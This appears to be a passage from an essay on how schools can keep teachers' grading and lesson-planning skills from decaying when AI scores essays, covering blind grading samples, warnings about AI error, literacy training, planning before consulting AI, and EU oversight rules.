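A teacher could similarly grade part of each set of essays before seeing the AI's scores. Grading 12 of 120 essays this way, at ten minutes each, would take two hours. The teacher could then compare the two sets of scores to check both the AI's grading and their own.

Suppose the AI's scores for the 12 essays average 6 points out of 100 below the teacher's, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the AI is probably harsher than the teacher. An average gap of 3 points in 12 essays could easily be due to chance. After five such sets, the teacher would have 60 blind scores, enough to detect a 3-point gap.

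Some kinds of bias take a much larger sample to detect. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) calculated how many human-scored essays it takes to show that an AI is consistently too harsh or too generous. Very few were often enough for grammar and similar features, where the AI was much harsher than people, but content and organisation typically required far more. A teacher who checks twelve essays might therefore find that an AI is too strict about commas but not notice that it misjudges arguments. The study tested older open models, but small samples probably carry the same risk with newer ones.

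The average gap can also hide errors. If an AI scores strong essays too low and weak ones too high, the errors could cancel out, so the sample should include both kinds of essay. Software could pick four essays from the top, middle and bottom of the AI's ranking and show them in random order without any scores.

Even a good blind sample can miss rare mistakes. If the AI has badly misjudged 6 of the 120 essays, 12 chosen at random have only about an even chance of including at least one of them. Students therefore still need a way to challenge their scores.

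When the teacher and the AI disagree, the comparison doesn't show who is wrong. A colleague who hasn't seen either score could grade the essays where their scores differ most. The school could also mix in one or two essays that a panel has already graded. If the teacher's scores for these drift away from the panel's over a few years, that is a sign of skill decay.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists deciding before seeing the AI's decision among the strategies researchers have studied for reducing over-reliance, and adds that explanations of the AI's reasoning don't reduce it by themselves. No trial seems to have tested whether blind grading maintains teachers' grading skill, so 12 essays is a guess, and the FAA's caution about quotas applies too. A first-year teacher, who is still acquiring the skill, probably needs to grade many more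 than 12.

Schools would also have to make sure that teachers practise without AI. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying practice on normal flights, that pilots avoid it for fear that the flight recorder will flag them for small deviations, and that the least experienced pilots practise least.

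Teachers might behave the same way if managers could see how often their blind scores differed from the AI's. A nervous teacher could guess the AI's score, and a guess in the low 60s would usually be close. The two sets of scores would then agree, but the comparison wouldn't test the teacher's own judgment. To avoid this, a school could let teachers keep their results private and leave them out of appraisals.

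### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

A warning takes seconds to read, so it would be an excellent measure if it worked. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in a task where people diagnosed an invented disease. People looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and made each diagnosis by deciding which colour was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each picture. It was always wrong about one type of picture, which had a 60/40 split between the colours, and right about the rest. After 60 pictures, the researchers switched the AI off and people classified 25 more alone.

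In the first experiment, with 175 students, some learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. They made errors on 13% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, compared with 29% for students who knew nothing about its accuracy. Students who heard the same information framed as 80% of suggestions being correct made errors on 20%. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors, from about 30% to 17%.

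The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new people and added a group that never had AI. The warning now made little difference while the AI was on.

| Group in the third experiment | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

*Errors are on the type of picture that the AI got wrong.*

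The right-hand column measures mis-skilling, because people were repeating the AI's mistake without the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced mis-skilling. Their evidence is that the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, which is the comparison that tests the warning. The 9-point gap is encouraging but could be due to chance.

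The result is more worrying than reassuring for schools, because people who could do this task almost perfectly alone got about a third of these pictures wrong with the AI's help, even after a warning. Faults in an essay are much harder to see than the colour of some cells. But the participants were students and online workers doing a quick task with no real patients, and an experienced teacher might be harder to mislead.

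### Teaching people about AI

A lesson can warn students that AI makes mistakes and also explain why. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The students were randomly given either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The longer text took about four minutes to read. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT suggestions, half of which were wrong.

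Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% for the others. With so few students, that difference could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19% for the others, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

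General suspicion is wasteful when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 scores right, and a lesson changes teachers' behaviour as much as it changed the students'. The teachers would reject about 16 more correct scores but catch less than one more wrong score. They might regrade those 16 essays and arrive at the same scores. That would be good practice, but at ten minutes per essay it would take nearly three hours.

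In another experiment, by Peters and Scharlau, people received advice from an AI that got worse as the task went on. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where the two work, calls for scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

A longer lesson with practice in checking may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a question would get a good answer from AI, tried it, judged the answer and revised the question. Two days later, all the students used AI to solve science problems. The researchers suggested questions to ask it, some of which left out important information.

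Students from the workshop used 52% of these poor suggestions, while other students used 67%. When workshop students used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other students. They also got slightly better final scores. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and excluded 27 workshop students who missed the test. If those were mostly weaker students, the results would overstate the workshop's benefit.

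None of these studies involved teachers. If the pattern holds for them, a school would do better to have teachers practise finding errors in AI scores than to give them a leaflet. The blind sample also takes about two hours, and it exercises the teacher's own judgement as well.

*The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a short training module for people who use AI at work, recommends asking for the exact evidence whenever an AI's verdict is negative, rather than being suspicious of everything. The advice is based on a finding that teachers deferred more to a harsh score when they thought it came from AI. According to the module, nobody has tested this advice. In grading, it would also miss overly generous scores, which the same teachers corrected even less well than harsh ones.

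### Planning first and asking AI later

Trainee teachers face what Doucet (2026), in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, calls the novice's dilemma. The people who most need AI's help are often the least able to tell when its output is wrong.

Changing the order of work could reduce this problem. A trainee would plan a photosynthesis lesson alone, then ask an AI for its own version and criticise it. Having already decided how to find out whether pupils think plants get their food from the soil, the trainee can check whether the AI's lesson would reveal this too. A trainee who starts with the AI's lesson may never think to check this. The added criticism makes this slower than planning without AI, so it makes sense only as training.

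Some courses already use AI in a related way. *Teaching Teachers in the Age of AI* is an essay by a teacher educator who worried that ChatGPT would weaken the deliberate thinking that lesson planning requires. The educator and some colleagues redesigned their teaching so that trainees gradually take on more of the planning and stop to reflect at several points, including when they receive AI feedback. Because the AI comments on the trainees' work, they get less practice in finding the AI's faults.

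The essay reports one educator's experience and doesn't test the results, so most of the evidence for planning first comes from the experiments with students and programmers. In those, people who did the work themselves and asked AI for hints or explanations tended to learn more than those who took its answers. Criticising AI lessons could become less useful as the models improve. If the AI's lesson is better than the trainee's, the trainee may learn more by working out why.

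### Does a duty to review preserve the skill to review?

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which should cover most AI grading that counts. According to Vicente and Matute's summary of the Act's rules on human oversight, companies must design high-risk systems so that the person in charge can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override them. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

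A duty to review grades doesn't by itself preserve the skill to review them. A teacher can comply by glancing at each score and approving it, which gives no practice in grading. The accountants who lost their software also had a legal duty to check its reports, but they sent the reports off almost unread. Vicente and Matute complain that the law doesn't define good oversight or the abilities an overseer needs. So a school could follow the rules every year while its teachers slowly lost the skill the rules depend on. The Greek experiment with wrong scores suggests that the duty doesn't reliably protect students either.

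A rule could protect skill more directly by requiring teachers to grade some work before they see the AI's scores. A score given this way is evidence that someone formed a judgement, while an approval of the AI's score is not. But if inspectors demanded such evidence, they might only create more paperwork. It also seems too early for the law to specify how much work teachers must grade this way without evidence about how much practice they need.

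Official guidance is patchy. Doucet cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which reports that only half of American schools have AI policies and that 6% of teachers say those policies are clear. New South Wales, in Australia, offers more practical help. *AI and cognitive offloading*, a guest post on the website of Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, reports that the state trains teachers to build well-tested teaching methods into their requests for AI lesson plans. This should improve the lessons, and it makes teachers think about how to teach a topic before the AI answers.

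Doucet argues in the federation's own report on AI that AI should amplify teachers' judgement and never replace it. The report draws on three UNESCO commissions over fifty years, which described education as a human relationship, and on a United Nations panel that said teachers can't exercise judgement without decent working conditions, autonomy and a say in decisions about their work. A say in decisions would help teachers resist a tool that leaves them nothing to do but approve its output. The principles are reasonable, but a school can't use them to decide how many essays a teacher should read.

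Doucet proposes that teachers judge learning from observation and conversation as well as from finished work, because AI can now write a student's essay. This would also keep teachers in practice at judging arguments, even if AI scored the essays. But it is time-consuming, since a five-minute conversation with each of 120 students takes ten hours.

### Spending the time that AI saves

One objection to all these measures is that they use up the time schools bought AI to save. How much they use up depends on how closely teachers read the other essays. The table shows the hours needed for 120 essays, assuming that grading an essay by hand takes ten minutes, glancing at the essay and its AI score takes two, and reading the essay properly to check the score takes six. The two-minute and six-minute figures are invented.

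| How the teacher grades 120 essays | Hours |
|---|---|
| By hand | 20 |
| AI scores, with a glance at each essay | 4 |
| 12 graded blind, a glance at the rest | 5.6 |
| AI scores, with a proper reading of each essay | 12 |
| 12 graded blind, a proper reading of the rest | 12.8 |

A teacher who only glances at the AI's scores saves 16 hours. Grading 12 essays blind uses up about a tenth of that, while checking every score properly uses up half, so the objection applies much more to careful review than to the practice requirement. But blind grading mainly protects the teacher's skill, and the 108 students whose essays got only a glance still depend on the AI being right. That may be acceptable for a low-stakes exercise, but if a grade affects a student's future, the school should have every score checked properly, even though this saves less time.

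Blind grading also covers some work that a school would need to do anyway. The school needs to know whether its AI grader is accurate, and the best way to find out is to compare its scores with ones that people gave independently. If teachers already meet to compare how they graded the same essays, they could use the blind sample for that meeting.

The objection is stronger for lesson planning, where AI saves less time. Primary teachers in the Aila trial saved 49 minutes a week. If planning one lesson a week without AI took an extra half hour, it would use up well over half of that saving. However, those teachers used Aila for so few lessons that most probably don't need a practice requirement yet. A requirement would make more sense for new teachers and for anyone who now gets nearly every lesson from AI.

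Teachers also need time for blind grading. If a school responds to AI by giving them larger classes, two hours of blind grading becomes extra weekend work, and teachers will reasonably skip it. A school that wants them to do it has to count those hours when it sets teaching loads.
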